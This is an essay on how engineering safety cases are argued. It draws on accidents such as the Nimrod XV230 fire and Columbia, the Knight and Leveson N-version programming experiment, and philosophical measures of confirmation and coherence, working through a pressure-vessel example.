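GS Yuasa scanned every Boeing 787 battery for debris and for wrinkles in the windings, and rejected less than 1 per cent. Investigators later found that the scanners' resolution was too low to show either defect. They also found many defects when they took apart batteries already in service. The claim that every battery passed inspection may have been true, but defective batteries would have passed too.

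Rae and Alexander call this probative blindness. An activity is probatively blind if it gives people confidence in safety out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. They found examples in the history of four accidents or series of accidents, and the scanner is an example of only one type. On Deepwater Horizon, the crew had a test that could reveal the problem. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to see whether the cement at the bottom of the well would hold, and in three attempts the pressure rose again, a sign of a leak. The crew explained this away with an ad hoc rescue, a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of before, then ran a different test on another pipe and accepted that result.

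NASA made a different mistake with the foam that broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank. A briefing before one flight gave a 99 per cent probability that no foam would come off a particular area. The calculation left out several known losses and counted flights with no record of foam loss as flights on which no foam was lost. A later review put the chance of a loss from one part of that area at 10 per cent. On the shuttle Columbia's last flight, in 2003, foam from there fatally damaged the wing.

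These examples call for caution because Rae and Alexander chose well-documented disasters, where hindsight makes poor checks easy to spot. They present their explanations as tentative hypotheses, and they also want researchers to study organisations that have not had accidents. Another weakness is that their method identifies blind activities partly by the fact that nobody's beliefs changed, but a good test of a sound battery doesn't change anyone's beliefs either.

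It is more useful to ask what a check would have shown if the problem had been there. Philosophers call a belief sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, and *The safe, the sensitive, and the severely tested* (Gardiner and Zaharatos, 2022) connects this idea with severe testing. Engineers can often find out before any accident whether a check would detect a problem. GS Yuasa could have scanned batteries with known wrinkles. If the scanner reliably detected them, the inspection records would have been good evidence of whether other batteries had such wrinkles. Software reviewers can do the same by planting known faults and counting how many a review finds.

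Safety work can be useful without producing information. Training, for example, may make operators safer even if it reveals nothing about the system. The training record becomes misleading only when someone uses it as evidence of how the operators will perform.

### What is acceptable

The top claim is usually that a system is acceptably safe, which combines a factual claim with a value judgement. Suppose everyone agrees that the vessel has at most a 3.5 in 10,000 chance of bursting in a year. The owner may find that risk acceptable and a family next door may not, and no further pressure test will settle the disagreement. Other observations can still affect the disagreement, such as how far debris would travel or how many people live within range.

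If an author replaces "acceptable" with a regulator's numerical limit, observations can count against the claim that the vessel meets it. Whether the regulator chose the right limit is still a value judgement. The author should state that judgement and who made it, so that readers don't assume that everyone who accepts the number also accepts the risk.

### A working definition

For safety arguments, "testable" needs a narrower meaning than "open to refutation by some observation". The testable content of a safety case consists of the predictions that follow from its claims and meet four conditions:

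1. The prediction is about what the system, its operators or its surroundings will do, and not about what a document contains.
2. It specifies the conditions, the period and a single outcome.
3. The author has said in advance what result would count against it. For a failure rate, this means a number of failures in a given number of trials.
4. Somebody could recognise that result without first deciding whether the system is safe.

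A prediction can have testable content without having been tested. A check tests a prediction only if its result would probably have been different had the prediction been false. A claimed failure rate of one in a billion can have testable content even if the test is impractical. The claim that the 787's batteries had no wrinkles also had testable content, but the scans did not test it because they could not be relied on to show wrinkles.

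The third condition departs from Watkins, whose measure of content depends only on logic. Under it, two safety cases with the same wording could differ in testable content because only one author had said what would count as a failure. Staples gives a reason to accept this when he argues that falsifiability is more a matter of method than of logic, since anyone can rescue a refuted claim by adding exceptions afterwards.

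The definition also removes an oddity in the earlier examples, where the claims about site passes and exams met Watkins's requirement because together they implied that everyone on the site had sat an exam. That conclusion no longer counts, because it concerns a record of past exams. The claim "Everyone who is certified can set a valve to close within two seconds" counts because an inspector can test it by handing a certified technician a valve and a stopwatch.

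In the first engineer's safety case for the vessel, all three linked claims remain testable once the author has specified the conditions and the period. In the second engineer's safety case, the claims about certificates and the software review are no longer testable. The claim about steel remains partly testable, because a sample that breaks below its rated load would count against it.

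## Should safety claims be integrated or independent?

Linked claims together support a prediction, but if one claim is false, they no longer give a reason to believe the prediction. Engineers want an argument whose claims connect, but they also want safeguards, tests and reviewers that are independent of each other, and accidents have given them reasons for both.

### Fuel and a hot duct

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled in the air over Afghanistan, caught fire and exploded. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

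The heat came from a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air between engines so that the crew could shut them down and restart them in flight. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a compartment beside the No. 7 fuel tank. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, says the hot-air pipes were at 400 degrees. The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached the duct.

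Three design changes had created the danger. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit that used the same hot air in about 1979. In about 1989 British Aerospace also fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. We can write the result as three claims:

1. Fuel can reach the bottom of the compartment.
2. A duct there is hot enough to ignite it.
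3. Nothing in the compartment will put out a fire.

Together, these claims imply that the aircraft can have a fire that nobody on board can stop. If the first claim were false, the duct would have nothing to ignite. If the second were false, the leaking fuel would not ignite, and if the third were false, the fire might go out. So the danger is a joint consequence, like the prediction about the vessel's pressure. An analyst who lists fuel leaks and hot surfaces separately may judge each tolerable and never infer that together they could cause a fire.

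The Nimrod's safety case declared the aircraft safe. BAE Systems wrote most of it between 2001 and 2005, a Ministry of Defence project team finished it, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Review found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", and had not told its customer how much remained unfinished. The fire hazard from the duct, H73, was in both groups. The project team later rated it "tolerable". Army Technology reported that the team's leader told the inquest the explosion had been graded "improbable" and should have had a higher grade.

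H73 makes it harder to use this accident as an argument for integration. Somebody had noticed the combination of fuel and heat and recorded it as H73, but the analysts then failed to assess it properly. They could have neglected a claim in a linked argument too.

Still, the structure of an argument affects whether its conclusion survives unfinished work. In the first vessel case, the conclusion fails if the valve claim fails. On the Nimrod, the conclusion survived with two-fifths of the hazards still open, because people did not really base it on the hazards. The Review found that people widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. The fleet's history of fuel leaks and the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004 had not weakened this assumption, since each could pass for a maintenance problem when considered alone.

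Integration also has limits as a remedy, because a diagram with hundreds of boxes may connect every claim to every other and still make it hard to find the few that matter most. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity". He wanted short documents that concentrate on the worst hazards and are written with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

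### When the whole chain fails a test

Suppose engineers test the shut-off system on a spare vessel, strong enough not to burst. They raise the pressure past the set point, and it goes on to pass the limit. The sensor claim, the valve claim and the pressure claim together implied that this would not happen, so at least one of them is false:

(sensor and valve and pressure) ⊢ prediction

not prediction ⊢ not sensor, or not valve, or not pressure

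Three claims can be true or false in eight combinations. The failed trial rules out only the one in which all three are true, leaving seven. The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906, arguing that an experiment never tests a physical hypothesis in isolation. Deriving a prediction always takes other assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show which hypothesis or assumption is false. The vessel trial also relied on other assumptions, for example that the pressure gauge was accurate and that the technician produced the kind of surge the case covers. Counting those two, the failed trial leaves 31 of 32 combinations.

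Known failure rates can help engineers decide where to look. The limits used earlier were 0.001 for the sensor, 0.0001 for the logic and 0.002 for the valve. At those rates, a failure with a single cause would come from the valve about 65 per cent of the time (0.002 / 0.0031), from the sensor 32 per cent and from the logic 3 per cent. But those rates are claims in the same safety case, and a failed trial is some reason to doubt them.

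When safety claims are separate, it is easier to tell which one a failed test undermines. If a sample of steel breaks below its rated load, the result casts doubt on the claim about the steel but not on the claim about staff certificates. This is an advantage when a repair is urgent.

Linked claims can also have this advantage. If the engineers had put a recorder on the signal line and a timer on the valve, they might have found that the signal went out at once and the valve closed after 1.4 seconds. The pressure claim would then be false, unless an instrument was wrong. Duhem's problem is serious when people can test claims only together, as in the tick example, where no instrument could detect the microbe. Linking claims does not cause this problem, because an engineer can still observe what happens at every link.

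### Modules and their interfaces

Large systems have too many links for one team to watch, and their parts change over time. To deal with this, Tim Kelly at the University of York developed modular safety cases in the early 2000s, as did a group of British avionics companies later. Each part of the system has its own argument, called a module, with an interface that lists what the module guarantees and what it relies on. In GSN, an away goal refers to a claim that another module supports, and a contract symbol records how one module's guarantees meet another's needs.

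The vessel might have three modules:

| Module | Guarantees | Relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A signal within 0.1 seconds of the pressure passing the set point | An unfrozen sensing line |
| Valve | Closure within 2 seconds of a signal | A signal that lasts at least 0.5 seconds; a temperature from −10 to 40 °C |
| Vessel | Pressure below the limit if the gas stops within 2.1 seconds | A surge no larger than the design figure |

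If the operator buys a faster valve, only the valve module needs a new review, provided that the new valve relies on nothing extra. The table also shows that the valve needs a signal lasting half a second, which the sensor module does not guarantee. The valve might therefore fail to close even if each module is sound and passes all its tests. A reviewer can find this problem by comparing two columns, without a trial.

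Bloomfield and Rushby divide the work similarly, but by field of knowledge rather than by component, leaving specialist theories outside the argument. They say this allows "compositional reasoning", in which people assess the pieces separately before combining them.

Both methods can miss unintended connections, because interfaces usually describe the connections that designers intended. The Nimrod's fuel and hot-air systems were not designed to supply anything to each other, so a list of what each supplied to the other would have been empty, but they were connected because they shared a compartment. Aircraft engineers look for such connections with zonal analysis, in which they examine an aircraft compartment by compartment. A modular safety case also needs claims about which systems share a space, or it will describe modules as independent when they are not.

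### Indicators for individual claims

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who works on automated vehicles, has promoted another way to find the false claim. He attaches a safety performance indicator to individual claims in the safety case. Each indicator is a measurable quantity with a threshold, and a measurement past the threshold is a sign that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, includes these indicators.

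For the vessel's valve, the operator could log every closure and set the threshold at three slow ones in any block of 100. A valve within its limit of 1 slow closure in 500 would rarely reach that threshold. When a block does reach it, the operator knows the valve claim is in doubt and can act before the pressure reaches its limit. Assumptions can have indicators too, such as the temperature around the valve.

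The Nimrod's safety case should have contained the claim that fuel does not reach hot ducts. Leaks were a measurable sign that this claim might be false, but nobody was monitoring the trend in leaks across the fleet. When the aircraft's defenders cited its 30 years of flying, they were in effect counting accidents instead of checking whether the claim still held.

Indicators on separate claims can all look normal while the system is in danger. For example, a slow sensor will never trip an indicator that counts only missing signals. The operator also needs an indicator for the joint prediction, such as the highest pressure the vessel reaches each time it passes the set point. The joint indicator can reveal a fault nobody anticipated, and the separate ones help to locate it. Using both is about the best engineers can do about Duhem's problem, though each indicator relies on instruments that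 may be faulty.

### Three meanings of "independent"

People who ask for independence in a safety case may want any of three things.

Claims are logically independent if none of them follows from the others. Watkins's first rule for axioms requires this independence, and linked claims such as those about the sensor and the valve satisfy it.

Failures are statistically independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of another. Logically independent claims can concern failures that are statistically dependent. For example, frost might freeze the sensor and the valve on the same night, even though the claims about them don't imply each other. But if claim A implies claim B, the two can be statistically independent only if A is certainly false or B is certainly true. This is because the probability that both are true is P(A), and statistical independence would require it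 to equal P(A) × P(B).

Lines of evidence are independent if the errors in one are unrelated to the errors in the other. Two laboratories might test the same valve. Their results should not be statistically independent, since a good valve ought to pass in both places. What matters is that once we know the true state of the valve, one laboratory's result tells us nothing more about the other's. This is conditional independence, which Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, define in general as

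P(B | A, C) = P(B | A)

Here A is the state of the valve, and B and C are the two results. If both laboratories use the same faulty timer, the condition fails, and the second report adds little to the first.

An author can integrate claims logically while keeping the failures and the evidence as independent as possible. Integration and independence mostly stop conflicting once people say which kind of independence they want. The remaining practical question is whether the failures and the evidence really are independent.

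### Two channels with one cause

Suppose the operator adds a second shut-off channel to the vessel, with its own sensor, logic and valve, and each channel fails on 1 in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, the chance that both channels fail on the same demand is

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as ice in a sensing line that they share. Then the chance is

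0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00010081

or about 1 in 10,000. The shared tenth makes the system a hundred times less reliable than the first calculation suggested, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from it. A third channel on the same sensing line would hardly help. Engineers call one event that disables several safeguards a common-cause failure. In one aircraft crash, a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system that designers had triplicated for safety.

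The two failure rates alone don't determine how often the channels fail together, which could be anywhere from never to 1 in 1,000. To get the limit of one in a million, the author has to connect the two rates by adding the claim that the failures are independent. No two of these three claims yield that limit, so the set meets Watkins's requirement on the strong reading.

Independence can also be tested. Suppose the engineers know that each channel fails about once in a thousand demands, and they put both channels through 30,000 representative demands. If the channels are independent, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that they will fail together even once. If they share a tenth of their failures, the chance is about 95 per cent. A single joint failure would count against independence, and a run without any would count against the channels sharing a tenth of their failures. Directly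 supporting a joint failure rate of one in a million, however, would take about three million demands.

For the most demanding systems, such a test would take far too long. Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that the informal arguments that separately written programs fail independently are too weak to justify treating independence as an axiom. An author who claims a failure probability of one in a billion for a pair of programs because each achieves about 1 in 30,000 relies almost entirely on the untested assumption that their failures are independent.

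### Twenty-seven programs

Butler and Finelli had in mind N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and the finished versions vote on each output. With three versions, the system gives the right answer whenever at least two do. Engineers already used redundancy successfully in hardware, where copies of a part wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this benefit does not automatically extend to software, whose failures come from design faults. Supporters of N-version programming expected different programmers to make different mistakes.

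*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published in 1986 by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, reports a test of that expectation. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to clear of ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th program that they had strong reasons to trust.

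The versions were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. To test independence, Knight and Leveson used each version's own failure rate, p₁ to p₂₇, to work out how often two or more should fail on the same input. The chance that none fails is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and if P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, the chance of a multiple failure is P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. The published rates imply about 126 multiple failures in a million inputs. There were 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. Measured in standard deviations, the excess is

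z = (1,255 − 126) / √126 ≈ 100.5

A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the level of confidence they had chosen.

Part of the task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. One version failed 231 times because of this and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. Shared teaching doesn't explain the overlap, since the common faults they had analysed affected versions from both universities. Inexperience doesn't fully explain it either, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several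 faults with others.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the experiment for years. They said that the programmers were students working without a proper method, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that their own experiments had given different results. In one, programmers removed 82 faults from six versions before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

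In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their own programs before the acceptance tests, and that the resulting programs were at least as reliable as any for which the critics had published failure rates. Counting identical faults is also the wrong test, because a voting system compares outputs, and different faults can cause failures on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. A group at NASA did test for it, using 20 versions developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, and also rejected independence. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to that group.

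The criticism still has some force, because the experiment was limited. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience, and Knight and Leveson said themselves that the result might not extend to other applications. But a better development method might have produced fewer joint failures without making the programs' failures independent. Avizienis had predicted only a "low probability" of similar errors, and Knight and Leveson replied that nobody could test this because he had not said how low. Statistical independence is a prediction specific enough to test, and it was false in this experiment.

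They did not conclude that voting is useless. It made the system about 17 times more reliable, since on average a single version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000 and a group of three on 4 in 100,000. Had the versions failed independently, their published failure rates imply that a group of three would have failed on about one input in 900,000, making it more than 600 times as reliable as a single version. A safety case that assumed independence would have claimed this larger improvement, when it could honestly claim only the 17-fold one.

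The subject is current again because language models can write extra versions of a program cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports. But these versions may not be independent, because programs written by the same model could share mistakes.

### Two arguments for one conclusion

Safety engineers treat an argument as a chain of claims that holds only if every claim is true. If ten claims are each 95 per cent likely and the doubts about them are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If the doubts are related, the chance could be anywhere from 50 to 95 per cent. A shared cause of doubt can raise it, because ten claims that all depend on one laboratory's honesty are either all sound or all in doubt. In a system with redundant channels, a shared cause of failure does harm, because the system needs only one channel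 to work and the shared cause can disable them all.

One response to fragile chains is to build an argument that still holds if one claim fails. Nešić and colleagues regard that as a mistake within a single argument, because a premise the conclusion doesn't need is irrelevant to it. They calculate a lower limit on belief in the conclusion from the case in which every premise is true. They also want to avoid a problem with some earlier methods, which could leave belief in a conclusion high after a crucial premise had turned out to be false. An author can instead offer a second complete argument for the same conclusion, making what engineers call a two-legged argument. One leg might rest on testing and the other on mathematical verification of the design.

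In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Bev Littlewood and David Wright built a probability model of a two-legged argument about an idealised safety system, with one leg based on testing and the other on verification. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg reduced the doubt about the claim to a third of what remained after the first. But they found that a second leg could also lower confidence, even when all its evidence was favourable. They took no position on whether this happens when experts judge real systems.

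This could happen with the vessel, for example, if an analysis of the design leaves an engineer 90 per cent confident that the shut-off chain is good, meaning ten times better than its claimed limit. Otherwise the chain is bad, meaning worse than the limit. The second leg is the test of 965 trials. A good chain has about a 74 per cent chance of completing them all without a failure, compared with at most 5 per cent for a bad chain. There is also a 9 per cent chance that the recorder is broken and logs every trial as a success.

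If the recorder's condition is independent of the chain's, a clean log is strong evidence. But suppose the same contractor installed both, so that careful work means a good chain and a working recorder, while careless work means a bad chain and a 90 per cent chance of a broken recorder. The overall chance of a broken recorder is still 9 per cent.

| | Recorder unrelated to chain | Same contractor |
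|---|---|---|
| Chance of a clean log if the chain is good | 76.3% | 74.0% |
| Chance of a clean log if the chain is bad | 13.6% | 90.5% |
| Confidence in the chain after a clean log | 98% | 88% |

The last figure in the second column is

(0.9 × 0.740) / (0.9 × 0.740 + 0.1 × 0.905) ≈ 0.88

So the engineer's confidence falls from 90 per cent before the test to 88 per cent after a perfect result. It falls because a careless contractor's site nearly always produces a clean log, while a good chain with a working recorder fails the test about a quarter of the time. An author who only counted two favourable legs would have reported an increase in confidence.

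A technician can easily remedy this by feeding the recorder some known failures before the trials and checking that it logs them. If it does, and then logs none during the trials, confidence in the chain rises above 99.9 per cent, even though one contractor installed everything.

QinetiQ, the independent adviser, served as a kind of second leg in the Nimrod's safety case. The Review found that QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Its approval would have been the same whatever the reports contained, so anyone who treated it as further evidence that the aircraft was safe was counting BAE Systems' opinion twice.

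## Would a measure of degree work better than a yes-or-no requirement?

On the strong reading of Watkins's requirement, one unconnected certificate is enough to make a whole safety case fail, but on the weak reading even a hundred make no difference. Most real safety cases fall between the linked and unlinked versions of the vessel case, so it might be more useful to measure how connected a case is. Philosophers have devised such measures for scientific hypotheses, partly because of a puzzle about what a piece of evidence supports.

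### Tacking on an irrelevant claim

Suppose an engineer is 60 per cent confident that a valve is sound. She gives it a hard test, which sound valves pass 90 per cent of the time and faulty ones 45 per cent, and it passes. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, her confidence should rise to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.45) = 0.75

On the Bayesian view, evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability, so the test confirms that the valve is sound. The engineer also thinks it 80 per cent likely that the staff are certified, which has nothing to do with the valve. The probability that the valve is sound *and* the staff are certified was 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 before the test and is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 after it, so the test confirms the combined claim too. Philosophers call this the tacking problem, because when an irrelevant claim is tacked onto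 a well-tested one, the evidence will seem to support the pair.

Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, accept that the evidence confirms the combination but show that it usually confirms it less. They count a claim X as irrelevant if, once we assume the hypothesis H, adding X doesn't change the probability of the evidence E:

P(E | H and X) = P(E | H)

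If we measure confirmation by the increase in probability, it follows that

increase for (H and X) = P(X | H) × increase for H

For the valve, the probability of the combined claim rises by 0.8 × 15 = 12 percentage points, compared with 15 for the valve claim alone. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, is also higher for the valve claim alone, at 2 compared with about 1.6. But a third common measure, the new probability divided by the old, is 1.25 for both the valve claim (0.75/0.60) and the combined claim (0.60/0.48). Pitts, in *Irrelevant conjunction and the ratio measure or historical skepticism*, defends this tie, arguing that an irrelevant addition should make no difference.

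*Irrelevant Conjunction* (Crupi and Tentori 2010) extends the puzzle to evidence against a hypothesis. If the valve had failed its test, the engineer's confidence in it would have fallen from 60 to about 21 per cent, a drop of 39 points. Her confidence in the combined claim would have fallen from 48 to about 17 per cent, a drop of only 31 points. A safety case author who measured the damage by the drop in confidence could therefore reduce it by adding an irrelevant claim.

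### Breaking the claim into pieces

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz has a different answer, which he and Schippers set out in detail in *Genuine Coherence as Mutual Confirmation Between Content Elements* (2017). They first divide a hypothesis into content elements. Like Gemes's content parts, these exclude diluted consequences, and they cannot be split into shorter statements joined by "and".

Evidence then fully confirms a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of every content element that goes beyond the evidence, and of every combination of those elements. The valve test doesn't fully confirm the combined claim, because it leaves the probability that the staff are certified at 80 per cent.

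Schippers and Schurz are strictest when the hypothesis repeats the evidence. An example is the hypothesis that the valve passed yesterday's test and the staff are certified. The test result makes the first half certain and so raises the probability of the whole, but it gives no reason to believe the second half. Hawthorne and Fitelson would still count this as confirmation, but Schippers and Schurz do not, because nothing beyond the evidence has become more probable.

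Schippers and Schurz also define a degree of confirmation, which is the average over the pieces. For the combined claim about the valve and the staff, the piece about the valve gains 15 points, the piece about the staff gains 0, and the piece about both gains 12, so the average is 9. An irrelevant addition lowers this average on all eleven measures they examine, including the one that gave a tie.

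The separate figures are more useful to an inspector than the average because the zero shows which claim the test did not support. But they measure only how well one piece of evidence supports each claim. If the staff produce their certificates, both claims will have evidence and still be unrelated. Measuring integration requires comparing the claims with each other.

### Counting laws and patterns

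In 1974 Michael Friedman proposed that a theory unifies what we know by reducing the number of laws we have to accept independently. Philip Kitcher objected that some good explanations need two such laws. Wesley Salmon objected that almost any law can be split into several, such as separate laws of gravitation for large and small bodies. Roche and Sober think a change to Friedman's account can meet Kitcher's objection, but they find other serious problems with the idea of accepting laws independently. Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead, so that knowledge is unified when a few patterns yield many conclusions. But one pattern yields any conclusion: "Whatever God wants happens, and God wants this." Kitcher excluded it as too loose, but Schurz (2014) points out in *Unification and Explanation* that one can tighten it by adding a pointless detail, such as that God has white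 hair.

Schurz and Karel Lambert instead subtract from a score for each new hypothesis and add to it for each observation the hypothesis explains. A law that explains one observation lowers the score, while a law that explains many raises it. By the same reasoning, a bare warrant would lower the score because it yields only the conclusion it was written for, and a general claim about what certified technicians can do might raise it. Votsis (2015), in *Unification*, objects that too much depends on how someone chooses the amounts to add and subtract.

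### Connected and disconnected pairs

Votsis wants a measure that depends only on facts about the world. He calls two parts of a hypothesis connected if some consequence of one part and some consequence of the other meet at least one of these conditions:

1. Shared content: both entail something that is at least partly true.
2. Probability: one changes the probability of the other.
3. Joint entailment: together they entail an atomic proposition that neither entails alone.

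If α and β are the two consequences and δ is an atomic proposition, the last two conditions are

P(α | β) ≠ P(α)

(α and β) ⊢ δ, although α ⊬ δ and β ⊬ δ

Votsis counts only consequences that are atomic propositions, each of which truly describes one of the smallest states of affairs in the world. Without that restriction every pair of claims would be connected, because any two claims jointly entail their own conjunction. Votsis also excludes consequences with idle parts, since otherwise any two claims would share the content "one or the other is true".

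Joint entailment is close to organic fertility, with two differences. Watkins requires consequences that people can test, whereas an atomic state need not be observable. An atomic proposition must also be true, whereas a testable prediction can be false. Suppose the valve closes in time and the pressure still passes the limit. The three linked claims still meet Watkins's requirement, because they jointly entail a testable prediction, even though observation has refuted it. Under Votsis's condition, that prediction doesn't count as connecting the claims. An inspector applying this condition would therefore have to know whether a safety case's predictions are true before scoring it, although the case is supposed to help her decide that.

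Votsis regards this dependence on facts as the main strength of his approach. Two statements with the same content always get the same score, so rewording a list cannot make it more unified. But the approach commits him to the existence of smallest states of affairs, the kind of realism Oddie adopted.

To get a degree, Votsis counts pairs. He calls a hypothesis monstrous, after Frankenstein's creature, to the extent that its parts are disconnected:

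monstrousness = disconnected pairs / all pairs

He considers every way of splitting the hypothesis's content into two parts. For each split, he pairs the consequences of one part with those of the other. He then counts the disconnected pairs and divides by the total number of pairs.

His measure of unification is 1 minus this ratio, but without the condition about shared content. He drops that condition because unifying means bringing different things together, which repetition doesn't do. He also has to forbid overlap between the paired claims. Otherwise a repeated claim would count as connected under the probability condition, since the probability of any claim given itself is 1. Under these rules, stating in ten chapters that the valve closes in time doesn't make a safety case more unified.

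### Scoring the pressure vessel

One way to simplify the count is to treat each supporting claim as one part and check only whether two claims have a joint consequence with a single outcome.

| Pair of claims | What they predict only together | Connected? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and valve | If the pressure passes the set point, the valve closes in time | Yes |
| Valve and pressure | If a signal goes out, the pressure stays below the limit | Yes |
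| Sensor and pressure | Nothing | No |

One of the three pairs is disconnected, so the linked claims have a unification of 2/3. Adding the claim that the staff are certified creates three more pairs, all disconnected. Four of the six pairs are then disconnected, and unification falls to 1/3. The second engineer's claims about certificates, steel and software have no connected pairs, so their unification is 0.

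These scores are in a sensible order, and a stray claim lowers the score without failing the whole case. But longer chains also score lower. A chain of *n* claims has *n* − 1 connected pairs out of *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so its unification is 2/*n*. A perfect chain of ten claims scores only 0.2, less than the three linked claims with a stray certificate, even though every claim in the longer chain is needed. Counting each claim's connections is more informative. The valve claim has two, the sensor and pressure claims have one each, and the certification claim has none.

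The simplification leaves out every other way of dividing the content. Suppose the valve closes only when two sensors both send a signal. Given that the pressure has passed the set point, the two sensor claims and the valve claim together entail that the valve closes, but no two of them do. Votsis's full measure can capture this connection because it also puts both sensor claims on one side and the valve claim on the other.

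The simplified count also assumes that conditionals can be atomic. "If the pressure passes the set point, the valve closes in time" doesn't obviously describe one smallest state of affairs. If it can't be atomic, the sensor and valve claims as they stand are not connected by joint entailment. We can restore the connections by adding two background facts, that the pressure passed the set point on Monday and that a technician sent a signal by hand on Tuesday. The sensor and valve claims then entail that the valve closed on Monday, and the valve and pressure claims entail that the pressure stayed below the limit on Tuesday. The sensor and pressure claims still entail nothing new together, so the score is again 2/3, provided that events such as the valve's closing count as atomic.

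One of Votsis's examples suggests that some lists would score too high. He gives a high score to a long list of individual black ravens, because any two entries entail that there are at least two black ravens. He says that some part of this joint consequence must be atomic, but does not identify that part. By the same reasoning, a list of a hundred certified technicians would be highly unified. The reasoning also seems to apply to his example of a disunified hypothesis, which includes a raven on Earth and a decaying particle on Jupiter, because those two entail that there are at least two physical things. The counts for the vessel therefore don't rely on this reasoning.

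They also leave out the probability condition. If certified technicians fit better valves, learning that the staff are certified makes it more likely that the valve works, so the two claims are connected. The number of disconnected pairs falls from four to three, and unification rises to 1/2. But the safety case hasn't changed, and it still doesn't explain what certification has to do with the valve.

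### Safeguards that fail together

The probability condition causes more trouble when a system has two safeguards. Suppose a vessel has two shut-off channels, each of which fails on 1 in 1,000 demands, and the safety case claims of each that it will work on the next demand. If the channels fail independently, the truth of one claim doesn't change the probability of the other, so the condition doesn't connect them. If the channels share a sensing line that can freeze, the truth of one claim makes the other more probable, so the condition does connect them. Giving each channel its own line therefore makes the system safer but the claims less unified by this condition.

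Votsis's condition requires only a difference in probability, in either direction. Two channels that never fail together therefore also count as connected, because the success of one makes the success of the other very slightly less likely. So the safest arrangement and the most dangerous one both count as connected, while independent channels don't.

Measures of coherence, or how well a set of beliefs fits together, do take account of direction. Schippers and Schurz count beliefs as coherent to the extent that they raise each other's probability. They first break the beliefs into content elements, because otherwise clever wording could make almost anything coherent. In their example, someone could restate her belief that Elvis lives as a million beliefs: "Elvis lives or ticket 1 wins the lottery", "Elvis lives or ticket 2 wins", and so on. If she gives Elvis a 1 per cent chance of being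 alive and exactly one of the million tickets wins, learning that one of these statements is true raises the probability of any other from about 1 per cent to 99.99 per cent. Breaking the beliefs into content elements prevents this, since her only belief about Elvis is that he lives.

For the two channels, we can measure coherence by how much the success of one raises the probability that the other works. If J is the chance that both fail on the same demand, the increase is

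(J − 0.000001) / 0.999

| How the channels fail | Chance that both fail | Connected by the probability condition? | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | Yes | −0.000001 |
| Independently | 1 in 1,000,000 | No | 0 |
| A tenth of failures shared | About 1 in 10,000 | Yes | 0.0001 |
| Always together | 1 in 1,000 | Yes | 0.001 |

If each channel's own failure rate stays the same, coherence rises exactly in step with the chance that both channels fail, so a more coherent pair of redundant safeguards is more dangerous.

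The opposite holds for parts that the system needs together. Suppose a sensor and a valve each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, and the vessel is protected only if both work. If they fail independently, the protection fails on about 2 in 1,000 demands. If they always fail together, it fails on only 1 in 1,000, so more coherence makes this system safer. Nobody can tell from a coherence score alone whether a system is well designed, because the effect of coherence on safety depends on whether the system needs both parts or only one.

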